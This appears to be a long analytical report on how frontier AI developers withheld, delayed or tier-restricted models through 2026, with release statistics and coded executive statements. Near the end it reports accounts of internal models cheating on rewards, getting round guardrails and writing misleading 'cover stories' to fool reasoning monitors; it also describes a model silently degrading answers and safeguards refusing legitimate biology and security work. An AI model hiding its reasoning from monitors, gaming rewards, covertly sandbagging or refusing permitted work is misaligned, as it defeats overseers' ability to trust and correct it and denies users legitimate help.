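Google announced Imagen, which generates images from text, on 23 May 2022. It did not release the code or offer a public demonstration because of possible misuse and because the training data contained social biases and offensive material. Its successor, Imagen 2, reached users of Google's Bard chatbot on 1 February 2024, 619 days after Imagen was announced. By then people had been using rival image generators, including Stable Diffusion, for well over a year.

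Two voice models have worse release records. Meta announced Voicebox, which could imitate a voice from a two-second sample, on 16 June 2023 but kept the model and its code private because of the risk of misuse. It later put a research demonstration of a successor online, but never released Voicebox. OpenAI described Voice Engine and shared some samples on 29 March 2024, but a year later only a small group of partners could use it.

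OpenAI held back two very different models in July 2025. One had downloadable weights, and on 11 July Altman postponed it indefinitely so that the company could run more safety tests. Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ* reports that he pointed out OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were published. OpenAI published them 25 days later, on 5 August, under the name gpt-oss.

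On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It said it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. The public has since got a comparable model, but the date is uncertain. The earliest plausible candidate is GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and the latest is GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which puts the wait at between 145 and 411 days. GPT-6 Astra came top on a benchmark of much harder research mathematics, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*.

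OpenAI briefly withheld GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It strengthened its controls and released the model 27 days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The public version reviews code for security flaws but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*.

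Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro is the least certain entry. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026 but shelved the Pro model, as United Daily News reported in *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (2026). It later released Gemini 4. Because the Pro model has no firm announcement date, its case can count towards the outcomes but not the delays.

The last case is the model behind the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026. The public still had no access to it on 1 December, 56 days later. The next model on OpenAI's perplexity chart and Anthropic's research version of Claude don't count as cases, because neither is clearly a separate model.

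| Model | Announced or held back | Main reason given | Access meanwhile | Outcome | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 Feb 2019 | Fake news, impersonation, abuse | Smaller versions public; research partners | Released whole | 264 |
| Imagen | 23 May 2022 | Misuse, biased training data | Google only at first | Successor | 619 |
| Voicebox | 16 Jun 2023 | Misuse | Meta only | Never released | – |
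| Voice Engine | 29 Mar 2024 | Misuse of imitated voices | A few partners | Unresolved | Over 365 |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | 11 Jul 2025 | More safety tests | Unclear | Released whole | 25 |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | 19 Jul 2025 | Experimental research | OpenAI only | Successor | 145–411 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 Apr 2026 | Cybersecurity | About 50 organisations, with about 150 more invited | Successor, with limits | 63 |
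| Gemini 3.5 Pro | 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Successor | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 Aug 2026 | Cybersecurity | OpenAI staff and testers | Released with limits | 27 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 Sep 2026 | Scope and reporting | OpenAI only | Successor | 50 |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | 6 Oct 2026 | Unclear | OpenAI only | Unresolved | 56 so far |

### How often the public gets the model, and how soon

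| Outcome | Cases | Share of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Released whole | 2 | 18% |
| Released with limits | 1 | 9% |
| Replaced by a successor | 5 | 45% |
| Never released | 1 | 9% |
| Unresolved | 2 | 18% |

The most common outcome is that the developer never releases the model it announced but later releases a newer one that is at least as good. An observer who waits for the original model to go on sale will therefore often fail to notice that an equally good or better one is already available.

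In eight of the eleven cases, or 73%, the public eventually got the model or a successor. Excluding the two unresolved cases raises the share to eight of nine, or 89%, but that figure is biased upwards because a release resolves a case immediately, while a model that never comes out can remain unresolved for years. Depending on how the two open cases end, the final share will be between 73% and 91%.

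Unresolved cases distort the figures for delays even more, because a wait can be counted only once it has ended. Seven waits have ended and have lengths that are known at least approximately: 25, 27, 50, 63, 264 and 619 days, and between 145 and 411 days for the olympiad model. The median is 63 days, whichever date is right for the olympiad model. If the public gets OpenAI's mathematics model after 300 days, that wait will not appear in the figures until August 2027.

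The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, corrects for this. It counts each case for as long as anyone has observed it. Ten of the eleven cases have usable dates. The calculation goes as follows:

- By day 50, three waits have ended, so 70% of the models are still unavailable.
- On day 56 the mathematics model leaves the calculation, because nobody knows what happens to it next. Six cases remain.
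- On day 63 Fable 5 ends one of those six waits. The share still unavailable falls to 70% × 5/6, or 58%.
- The next wait to end is one of the remaining five. The share falls to 58% × 4/5, or 47%, which is below half.

The share falls below half at GPT-2's wait of 264 days, or at the olympiad model's wait if that was shorter. The corrected median is therefore between 145 and 264 days, at least twice the simple median. With only ten cases, one more could change the corrected median considerably. For example, counting Gemini 3.5 Pro from the launch of its Flash version in May would raise even the simple median above 100 days.

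All four models announced before 2025 were still unavailable on day 180, but of the five later ones with a known result and a usable date, at most one was (the olympiad model). Applying the rule of succession to those five gives a 14% to 29% chance that a newly announced model will remain unmatched for 180 days. Applying it only to the three flagships from 2026 with usable dates, none of which took more than 63 days, gives 20%.

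Competition could explain the change, because a developer that withholds its best model now loses customers to rivals within weeks. But the kind of model has also changed, since Imagen, Voicebox and Voice Engine were side projects for companies that earned their money elsewhere. The recent cases are a better guide to what will happen to a developer's next flagship, although they are few and most are OpenAI's.

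Even a wait of more than 180 days does not show that a company has permanently ended public release. If the standard definition had existed in 2019, OpenAI would have met it on 13 August, when GPT-2's largest version had been withheld for 180 days. OpenAI released that version 84 days later and later built a business on public access.

### The charge that withholding is marketing

Critics have suspected since GPT-2 that developers announce dangerous models to attract attention. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares Anthropic's announcement with OpenAI's in 2019 and finds "elements of a publicity stunt" in both. It accepts that Anthropic's caution may be justified. But Anthropic risked little by creating excitement while it prepared a commercial launch, as long as Mythos Preview was ahead of its competitors.

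Consistent with this, Anthropic launched Fable 5 to an audience that had been hearing about Mythos for two months, and charged twice as much for it as for its Opus models. According to the article, 99% of the flaws Anthropic claimed to have found were still unfixed in April. The company had also not reported how many it had validated, so outsiders had to take much of the danger on trust.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) grants that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he thinks Anthropic's caution was warranted, partly because he could check some of the evidence. He looked up the OpenBSD bug in the operating system's public records and found a recent fix surrounded by 27-year-old code.

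He also quotes Anthropic's comparison of how well two models exploited flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. These are the company's own results, but maintainers of widely used software had also noticed a change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, said that AI-written security reports had been obviously wrong until about a month earlier and were now good. Daniel Stenberg, who works on the data-transfer tool curl, was spending hours a day on such reports.

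The maintainers' accounts support the claim that AI had become good at finding flaws. They are weaker support for withholding Mythos Preview, since neither man attributed the reports to that model. If other AI tools were already producing such reports, attackers could use those tools too.

Anthropic's conduct after the launch is a better reply to the charge that it wanted only publicity. It could have quietly dropped the cybersecurity restrictions once customers were paying, but it was still vetting security professionals in October. It had also offered its partners up to $100 million of usage, though that figure is the list price and the usage would have cost Anthropic less to provide.

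The charge that companies withhold models for publicity fits GPT-6.1 Astra poorly, because few companies would advertise a product as less trustworthy than the one they already sell. Reece suspects OpenAI had a more modest publicity aim and arranged the Wall Street Journal interview so that developers would not arrive at the conference expecting the new model.

Predicting whether public release will end doesn't require settling the argument about why companies withhold models. A company that withholds a model for publicity plans to sell it, or something like it, soon, and one that is waiting for safeguards may also sell the model once they are ready. The worrying case is a company that has no plan to sell the model or anything like it, and such a company would have little marketing reason to announce it.

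### What an announcement is evidence of

Under the standard definition, an end to incremental public releases always starts with a developer announcing a model but withholding it. Developers that continue releasing models also do this. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each withheld at least one model, and all three launched new flagships in November.

Three out of three gives a rate of 80% under the rule of succession. The likelihood ratio is 1.25 (100% divided by 80%), which would raise a 5% chance of an ending to only 6.2%. The announcement is useful mainly because it starts the 180-day count.

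The company's statements about its plans may be more informative. In six of the cases, the developer gave the public some reason to expect a launch or a further decision. OpenAI promised in 2019 to discuss its GPT-2 strategy again within six months, gave a rough timescale for the olympiad model and described Astra as an upcoming product. It was still preparing its open-weight model for release, and it promised more models when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic explained how it intended to make Mythos-class models safe enough for everyone. The public got the model or a successor in all six cases. For Imagen, Voicebox and Voice Engine, the developers gave no comparable reason to expect a release, and only Imagen's successor is known to have become generally available.

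This could easily be a coincidence. If the developers' plans made no difference, both failures would still fall among those three cases one time in twelve (3/9 × 2/8). The true odds of a coincidence are higher, because anyone sorting the cases now already knows how they ended, which is the mistake Grabo warned about. The pattern needs testing on new cases, by recording on the day of each announcement whether the developer has described a route to general availability and checking the outcome later.

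Later updates can be checked in the same way. Anthropic reported progress towards wider access on days 51 and 56, and released Fable 5 on day 63. A developer that had quietly abandoned its plans for wider release could keep issuing hopeful updates, but each one would make the eventual failure to release more embarrassing. If a developer stopped mentioning general access, or dropped it from its stated goals, that would be a stronger warning than the original decision to withhold the model.

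### Models that developers never announced

All eleven cases may be unrepresentative because the developer chose to talk about the model. A company that expects to release a model eventually can use an announcement to prepare customers, recruit testers and get credit for being careful. A company that means to keep a model for itself has fewer reasons to announce it, and doing so would alert competitors and regulators.

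Some unannounced models reach the public, as GPT-4 did after six months inside OpenAI, but others never will. Standart reports that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face mainly involved an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many models developers have secretly withheld and never released, or how many they withheld secretly and released later. Counting these models could greatly change the share of withheld models that never came out, which is currently 1 out of 11. If developers had secretly withheld ten more models and released none of them, the share would be 11 out of 21, or 52%. If they had eventually released all ten, as happened with GPT-4, it would be 1 out of 21, or 5%.

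The public record is therefore a reasonable guide to what happens to models after they are announced, but not to what happens to internal models in general. It would also become less reliable if developers began withholding models for different reasons. So far they have mostly cited misuse, unfinished safeguards or faults in the model, all of which they can hope to fix. If a company kept a model because it was more valuable in-house than on sale, as Stix and colleagues expect, better safeguards would not lead the company to release it.

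Observers can partly check developers' announcements by recording whether developers later announce the models that leaks and incidents reveal. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about two weeks after a leak revealed it. If developers start leaving more such models unannounced, or confirming them only when an incident forces them to, their announcements will cover a shrinking share of what they have built.

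## Public versions with fewer capabilities than restricted ones

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched two configurations of one model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The launch shows how a developer can keep to its schedule and still give the public fewer of each model's capabilities. Observers have to compare what the two versions will do, because they cannot detect the difference from the time between launches or the wait for a withheld model.

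### How one model becomes two

Most of the difference comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests on protected topics. When a classifier detects one, the public version may refuse it, or a weaker model may answer instead. Anthropic chose the second approach for Fable 5 and tells users when a weaker model has answered.

In one field, advanced AI development, Anthropic at first hid the restriction. If a customer wanted help with work such as designing machine learning chips or pretraining a language model, Anthropic had Fable 5 give a worse answer without any notice, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and objected to a model silently corrupting its answers to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's own goals. After researchers protested, Anthropic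 replaced the hidden method with a fallback to an Opus model.

A developer can also hold a capability back during training, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. It limited their gains in skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving language model architectures, so both are roughly on par with the older Opus 5.5 in those areas (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Comparing the public version with the restricted one would not reveal this limit. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR had tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released model.

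OpenAI also uses classifiers, and it trains specialised models for some vetted customers. It built GPT-5.6-Cyber from GPT-5.6 Sol and trained the new model to do certain security tasks better and refuse fewer of them.

### Anthropic's Fable and Mythos

| Public version | Who could use the restricted version | Main work withheld from the public | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|
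| Fable 5, 9 June | Project Glasswing partners | Offensive cybersecurity, most biology and chemistry, frontier AI development | $10 / $50 |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September | A set of vetted US organisations | Exploits, penetration testing, professional biology | $10 / $50 |
| Fable 5.2, 9 November | Vetted security teams and life scientists | Exploits, penetration testing, most biology research | $8 / $40 |

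Each Mythos model costs the same as its Fable counterpart, so what keeps customers out is the vetting.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. According to IlSoftware.it, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported that standard cancer terminology was enough to trigger the safeguards. On 7 August the company narrowed the filter, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that users could now get help with lab results and symptoms, but that requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Professional biologists therefore couldn't use Fable 5 for their research.

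The next version, Fable 5.1, lifted some of the restrictions on cybersecurity. It can find vulnerabilities in software but not write exploits, and it still hands off requests for penetration testing, in which a security team simulates an attack. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* also describes two routes to Mythos 5.1, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program. Only US organisations had access at first, but Anthropic was working with the US government to admit others.

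With Fable 5.2, Anthropic cut the price by a fifth and reported about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. It also made Mythos 5.2 available to Claude Enterprise customers, including those who haven't passed the cyber programme's vetting, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. More companies can now use the restricted model, but only for a task Anthropic chose, so it still isn't generally available.

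### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI vets customers for security work through a programme called Daybreak, which has had two tiers since August 2026. Individuals and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, but only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, which is for advanced testing and vulnerability research. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, and warns that buying its products does not guarantee approval.

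At first, Blue removed the system-level guardrails from GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's best public model. It has done less for users of later models.

| Model | What Daybreak Blue changes |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Sol | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Fewer refusals, but only for users in an organisation approved for Red |
| GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra | Nothing |

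A self-employed security researcher approved for Blue can therefore get fewer refusals than other customers from GPT-6 Sol, but not from the newest models. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-6.2 system card, which thezvi quotes, that it had "tightened access to more permissive configurations". Greater risk is a plausible reason, since OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity but rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High. Access to its specialised model GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval in addition to Red.

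GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, which is 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, according to TecAdmin. OpenAI says GPT-6.2's tighter safeguards also restrict some legitimate security testing.

### Gemini 4 Argon's two weeks of restricted access

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and gave it first to cybersecurity partners in its Fairwind Program. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the program is for high-priority defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services. The headline *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) suggests that these partners got a version with fewer safeguards than the one the public would later use.

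Google planned to give paying API customers and AI Ultra subscribers access next, but gave no date, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. The wider release came 13 days later, on 13 October. The introductory price was $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, due to double on 1 December. AI Pro subscribers apparently also had access to Argon by 18 November, when Gemini 4 Neon replaced it in the Gemini app.

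Google did much the same with Gemini 4 Carbon, which went to defenders in late October and became generally available on 10 November. In both cases, vetted customers got early access to the whole model. It is unclear how much cybersecurity work the public versions still refuse, so this indicator is hardest to measure for Google.

### Four ways to measure what the public is missing

Anthropic restricted Fable 5's work in three fields: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and frontier AI development. Its classifiers also look for distillation, which isn't a field of work. Fable 5.2 still has limits in all three fields, although Anthropic now allows some work in the first two that it previously withheld. Counting fields would miss this change, so an observer should also list the tasks withheld within each.

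The restricted model Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, and the public Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored only 0.7 points higher than Fable 5.2. Both comparisons use Anthropic's figures, and because the benchmarks differ, they don't show that the gap is shrinking. The table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives only the restricted model's scores for hacking and protein design, where the gap should be largest.

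Independent tests found larger effects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its score fell to 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures, so the safeguards must have blocked roughly two in five questions. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks the safeguards sent to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. These rates imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks, if every task counted equally.

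**Legitimate requests blocked.** Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. That is much lower than the 15% for benchmark problems, but most customers use the model for other work. An average over all sessions also doesn't show how badly the safeguards affect specialists.

Anthropic's later figures are all reductions. It expected users of its coding tool to see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. With Fable 5.2, cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. The two cybersecurity figures cover different products, so they can't be combined into a total reduction. Some of the first reduction also came from allowing a kind of work that Anthropic had previously blocked on purpose.

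It is also unclear how many of the blocks were mistakes. TecAdmin says the 55% reduction was in blocks of legitimate requests, whereas Help Net Security reports it for blocks in general. The number of blocks can also fall because frustrated users leave. If 100 biologists each get one block a day and 60 of them switch to another company's model, blocks fall by 60% even though the filter hasn't changed.

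Testing each version on the same requests avoids this problem. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed requests for advanced security work, such as bypassing a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Daybreak Blue made little difference because it removes the outer guardrails but not the model's trained tendency to refuse. The test is internal and covers only high-risk work, so it overstates how often an ordinary defender would be refused. Still, defenders were reporting high refusal rates across several companies' models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

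**Users who qualify.** In June, about 200 organisations belonged to Project Glasswing. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities, so Glasswing covered at most 0.1% of them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that Chris Boehm, a technology executive at the security company Zero Networks, thought access for 200 organisations barely helped the industry. In April, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of vetted defenders, according to Trend Hunter's *OpenAI Grants Verified Defenders Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber* (2026). Current membership figures for the verification programmes and both Daybreak tiers would make this measure much more useful.

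### Making release safe enough, or ending it field by field

Anthropic defends its broad filters by arguing that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, with no benefit to customers outside the blocked fields. On this reading, tiered access keeps public release going. Fable 5's users got nearly all the capabilities of a model that Anthropic might otherwise have kept for its partners, and the company made more of them available in August and September.

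The other reading is that tiers let a company end public release one field at a time, without cancelling a launch. Each restriction affects few people and has a reasonable justification. Once a company has a vetting programme, it can easily move another field behind it. OpenAI's successive limits on Daybreak Blue fit this reading, and so does Anthropic's treatment of AI research, where Stix and colleagues expect in-house use to be most valuable. However, Anthropic limited only some research skills and says that related abilities, such as coding, did not get worse.

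Whether the public eventually gets access to withheld work is a better test than a fall in mistaken blocks. A company would want fewer mistaken blocks even if it meant to keep cybersecurity and biology work for vetted customers, so a fall can't settle the question. Anthropic's record of opening withheld work to the public, up to 1 December, is as follows.

| Kind of work | Withheld from | Opened to the public | Days |
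|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday biology and medical questions | 9 June | 7 August | 59 |
| Finding software vulnerabilities | 7 April | 1 September | 147 |
| Professional biology research | 9 June | Not yet | 175 so far |
| Penetration testing and writing exploits | 7 April | Not yet | 238 so far |

The April dates refer to Mythos Preview, which Glasswing partners could already use for security work. If tiers serve to make public release safe enough, the two waits that are still open should end, new models should not keep adding fields to the list, and more people should qualify for restricted versions as vetting improves. If tiers are instead a step toward ending public release, the list should grow, the old entries should stay on it, and the number of people who qualify should stay flat or fall.

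The evidence so far slightly favours the first reading for Anthropic, which has opened two kinds of work within five months. But those were probably the easiest to open, because they are the furthest from an attack or weapon. OpenAI's changes since August point towards the second reading, though they cover only three months, during which its models became more dangerous.

Under the looser variant of the definition, Anthropic has already ended incremental public release. It confirmed Mythos Preview on 7 April, and 180 days later, on 4 October, no public model would do all the security work that vetted partners could do with Mythos Preview. OpenAI would meet the same variant on 3 February 2027 if its 7 August statement about GPT-6 Astra counts as confirmation and the public still can't do the advanced security work open to Red customers. Neither case meets the standard definition, because Fable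 5 and the public version of Astra were general-purpose models comparable in overall capability to the restricted ones.

### How much weight the tiers deserve

A restricted version is weak evidence that a developer is ending public releases, since all three leading developers offered one in 2026 and kept launching public models. Tightening the tiers is stronger evidence, but it is still common. Anthropic added a limit on AI research skills and OpenAI narrowed Daybreak Blue, while Google made no clear change. With two of three developers tightening their tiers, the rule of succession puts the rate among those still releasing public models at 60%. Even if every ending involved such a tightening, the likelihood ratio would be 1.67, which would raise a 5% chance of an ending to 8.1%. It would be stronger evidence if a company kept a field closed to the public for a year and stopped mentioning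 plans to open it, but not enough time has passed to observe this.

A company could reduce the capabilities of its public models for years before it withheld one entirely, so this sign could give a long lead time. The standard definition might eventually cover these reductions too. Epoch AI can normally test only public versions, and safeguards that interfered with enough of its benchmarks would lower the public model's score below the restricted one's.

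The rules for each tier are fairly easy to find on launch and help pages. However, OpenAI updates its Daybreak page in place, so observers have to save dated copies to detect gradual changes. Hidden degradation and limits during training are much harder to detect. Outsiders know about Anthropic's use of both largely because the company disclosed it.

Companies can easily choose flattering percentages, and few outsiders can check them. Companies would find it harder to fake good results if an independent organisation sent the same set of legitimate requests to each new public model and kept most of the requests secret.

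The three companies' tiers are far from independent signs. All three companies give cybersecurity defenders special access, and they introduced or expanded these programmes as their models became better at hacking. The tiers also overlap with the record of withheld models, because Mythos 5 went to the same partners as Mythos Preview. Treating Mythos Preview's restriction, Mythos 5's restriction and Fable 5's cybersecurity filter as three warnings would count one decision three times.

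## Changes in what AI company leaders say about release

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which explained how new safeguards were guiding the pace of its work. The post cited the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra sixteen days later, so the post did not mark a retreat from public release.

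Companies often discuss a change before they make it, so a shift in how their leaders talk about release could give more warning than a missed launch. But leaders don't always act on what they say, and they often discuss danger, training and release together. An observer therefore needs a fixed rule for classifying their statements.

### A coding rule

The observer asks what the speaker says about making the company's next best model generally available, and gives the statement one of four codes.

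| Code | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Promise | "Everyone will get the new model next month." |
| Conditional | "Everyone will get the new model once it passes our tests." |
| Internal only | "We may keep models like this one for our own researchers." |
| None | "We should train the next model more slowly." |

A statement with both a promise and a condition counts as conditional. The classification is based on the speaker's own words because journalists can describe the same decision differently. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called this a delay, while CBS News reported that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model. OpenAI's own statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" counts as conditional.

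The observer also records the type of each statement. Policy texts deserve the most weight, since staff and sometimes regulators can hold a company to them. For example, OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. Official essays come next, then interviews and social media posts, and finally anonymous statements by staff, which do not commit anyone to anything.

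Even a written policy binds a company only until the company revises it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans for periodic updates among the features that companies' policies share. Some policies also give executives a lot of discretion. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its recommendations.

A company's position counts as changed only if a later statement is coded differently from an earlier one of the same kind, or if a more binding statement replaces a less binding one. Comparing an executive's 2023 essay with a worried employee's 2026 leak would mostly show differences in how executives and worried employees talk.

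### OpenAI's conditions move from release to training

OpenAI's 2023 essay on AGI made only a conditional promise of continued release, because the company reserved the right to change its plans. OpenAI (2025) still named iterative deployment as a foundation of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* committed the company not to deploy a model at its High risk level until it had sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For models at the Critical level, it also required safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". This policy still only set conditions on release, but it meant that OpenAI already had rules for a very capable model that it might never deploy.

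By September 2026 OpenAI was calling for conditions on training itself. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success). Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk that industries such as aviation use. OpenAI called that standard an aspiration and admitted it would be hard to meet.

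On 18 November, the company published an account of how it manages risk from training to deployment. According to Exame, the company cited its training pauses and said it had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow time to meet its safety criteria. Six days later, a spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the pace of releases. Both statements are conditional, like the 2023 essay.

OpenAI's code has stayed the same since 2023, but its conditions now apply earlier, when a model's failure to meet them delays its use by staff as well as customers.

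The company's actions in the same week are also evidence against a retreat from public release. On 17 November it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model it had deployed externally at its High level for AI self-improvement, according to the system card that thezvi quotes. A company planning to keep its best models for its own research would have most reason to withhold this kind of capability.

### Safe Superintelligence and Anthropic

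Safe Superintelligence is the only developer here whose official plan is coded as internal-only. Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the company in 2024 with a plan to sell nothing before superintelligence, but he has since softened that position. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he now placed more importance on deploying AI incrementally, and that even a company heading straight for superintelligence would release it gradually. The company keeps the internal-only code because an interview is less binding than a company's stated plan. Still, Sutskever had moved towards incremental release a year before staff at other developers were discussing a move away from it.

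Anthropic rewrote its main policy document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. In April, the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview, although the policy did not require it to. Anyone following only the policy would have had no warning of Anthropic's most important restriction of the year.

Anthropic's April announcement was more informative. It was conditional, because the company hoped to offer equally capable models once it had better safeguards. At least one retelling left that hope out. On 29 April, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) listed six alarming facts about AI, including that a developer wouldn't release one of the latest models to the public because it was so powerful. Six weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5.

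In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for AI models' capabilities to improve more slowly, but added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026). PBS quoted Anthropic as saying that it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". None of these statements is about release, so none gets a release code.

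eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Anthropic has argued for legally enforceable ways for competing companies to coordinate the development and release of more powerful models. If such an agreement existed, a company might have to wait for its rivals or a regulator before launching a model.

### From staff warnings to a debate about release

AI company employees had been raising alarms for most of 2026. In February, some researchers quit over the dangers of the technology, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, Fortune (2026) reported. On 8 September, three Anthropic researchers publicly warned that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity this decade. Mills's article of 24 November differed from these warnings about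 danger and speed because it was about whether the public should get the next models at all.

Her headline described "models too powerful to ever release", but the article is more cautious. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. In internal tests, the models were hard, perhaps impossible, to contain or control.

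The sources gave two technical reasons. The first is that more capable models get better at earning rewards in reinforcement learning by cheating, including by getting round safety guardrails. The second is that researchers have relied on models writing out their reasoning step by step, so that a monitor can catch a plan to break the rules, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the monitors. One researcher said that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

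People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally, or to stop training new ones. Some insiders thought the control problem was fixable. According to Business Today, researchers warned that internal testing and use carried risks too.

Neither company announced a decision. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. This agrees with METR's 2025 argument about dangers before deployment. The statement doesn't commit Anthropic to releasing models, because a company with this view could also decide not to build them.

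The staff accounts get the internal-only code and the companies' replies are conditional. Under the coding rule, then, neither company has changed its position.

Parts of the report have independent support. OpenAI's own perplexity chart includes a model that the public can't use, and unreleased models took part in the Hugging Face break-in. The reported debate over internal-only use is harder to check. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* points out that Mills does not name the employees who feared that executives would put profits first, and does not include a response from executives. Readers can't tell whether the people discussing internal-only use have any say in the decision. Worried employees also have more reason than contented ones to call a journalist.

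But executives may be more worried than they sound. Jacob Coxon, one of the three Anthropic researchers, who had resigned that day, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If he is right, official statements will lag behind what leaders believe, and staff accounts may be the earliest sign of a change, though companies still went ahead with the launches that autumn.

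### Proposals to limit capability

Two days before Mills's article, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits on AI development in the essay accompanying the company's perplexity figures. Developers would agree not to train models past a certain score until they reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's reasoning. OpenAI would also like developers to agree on how to test such models, and on how to challenge the safety case for each one, by the time anyone first uses it, whether inside the company or as a customer.

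PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

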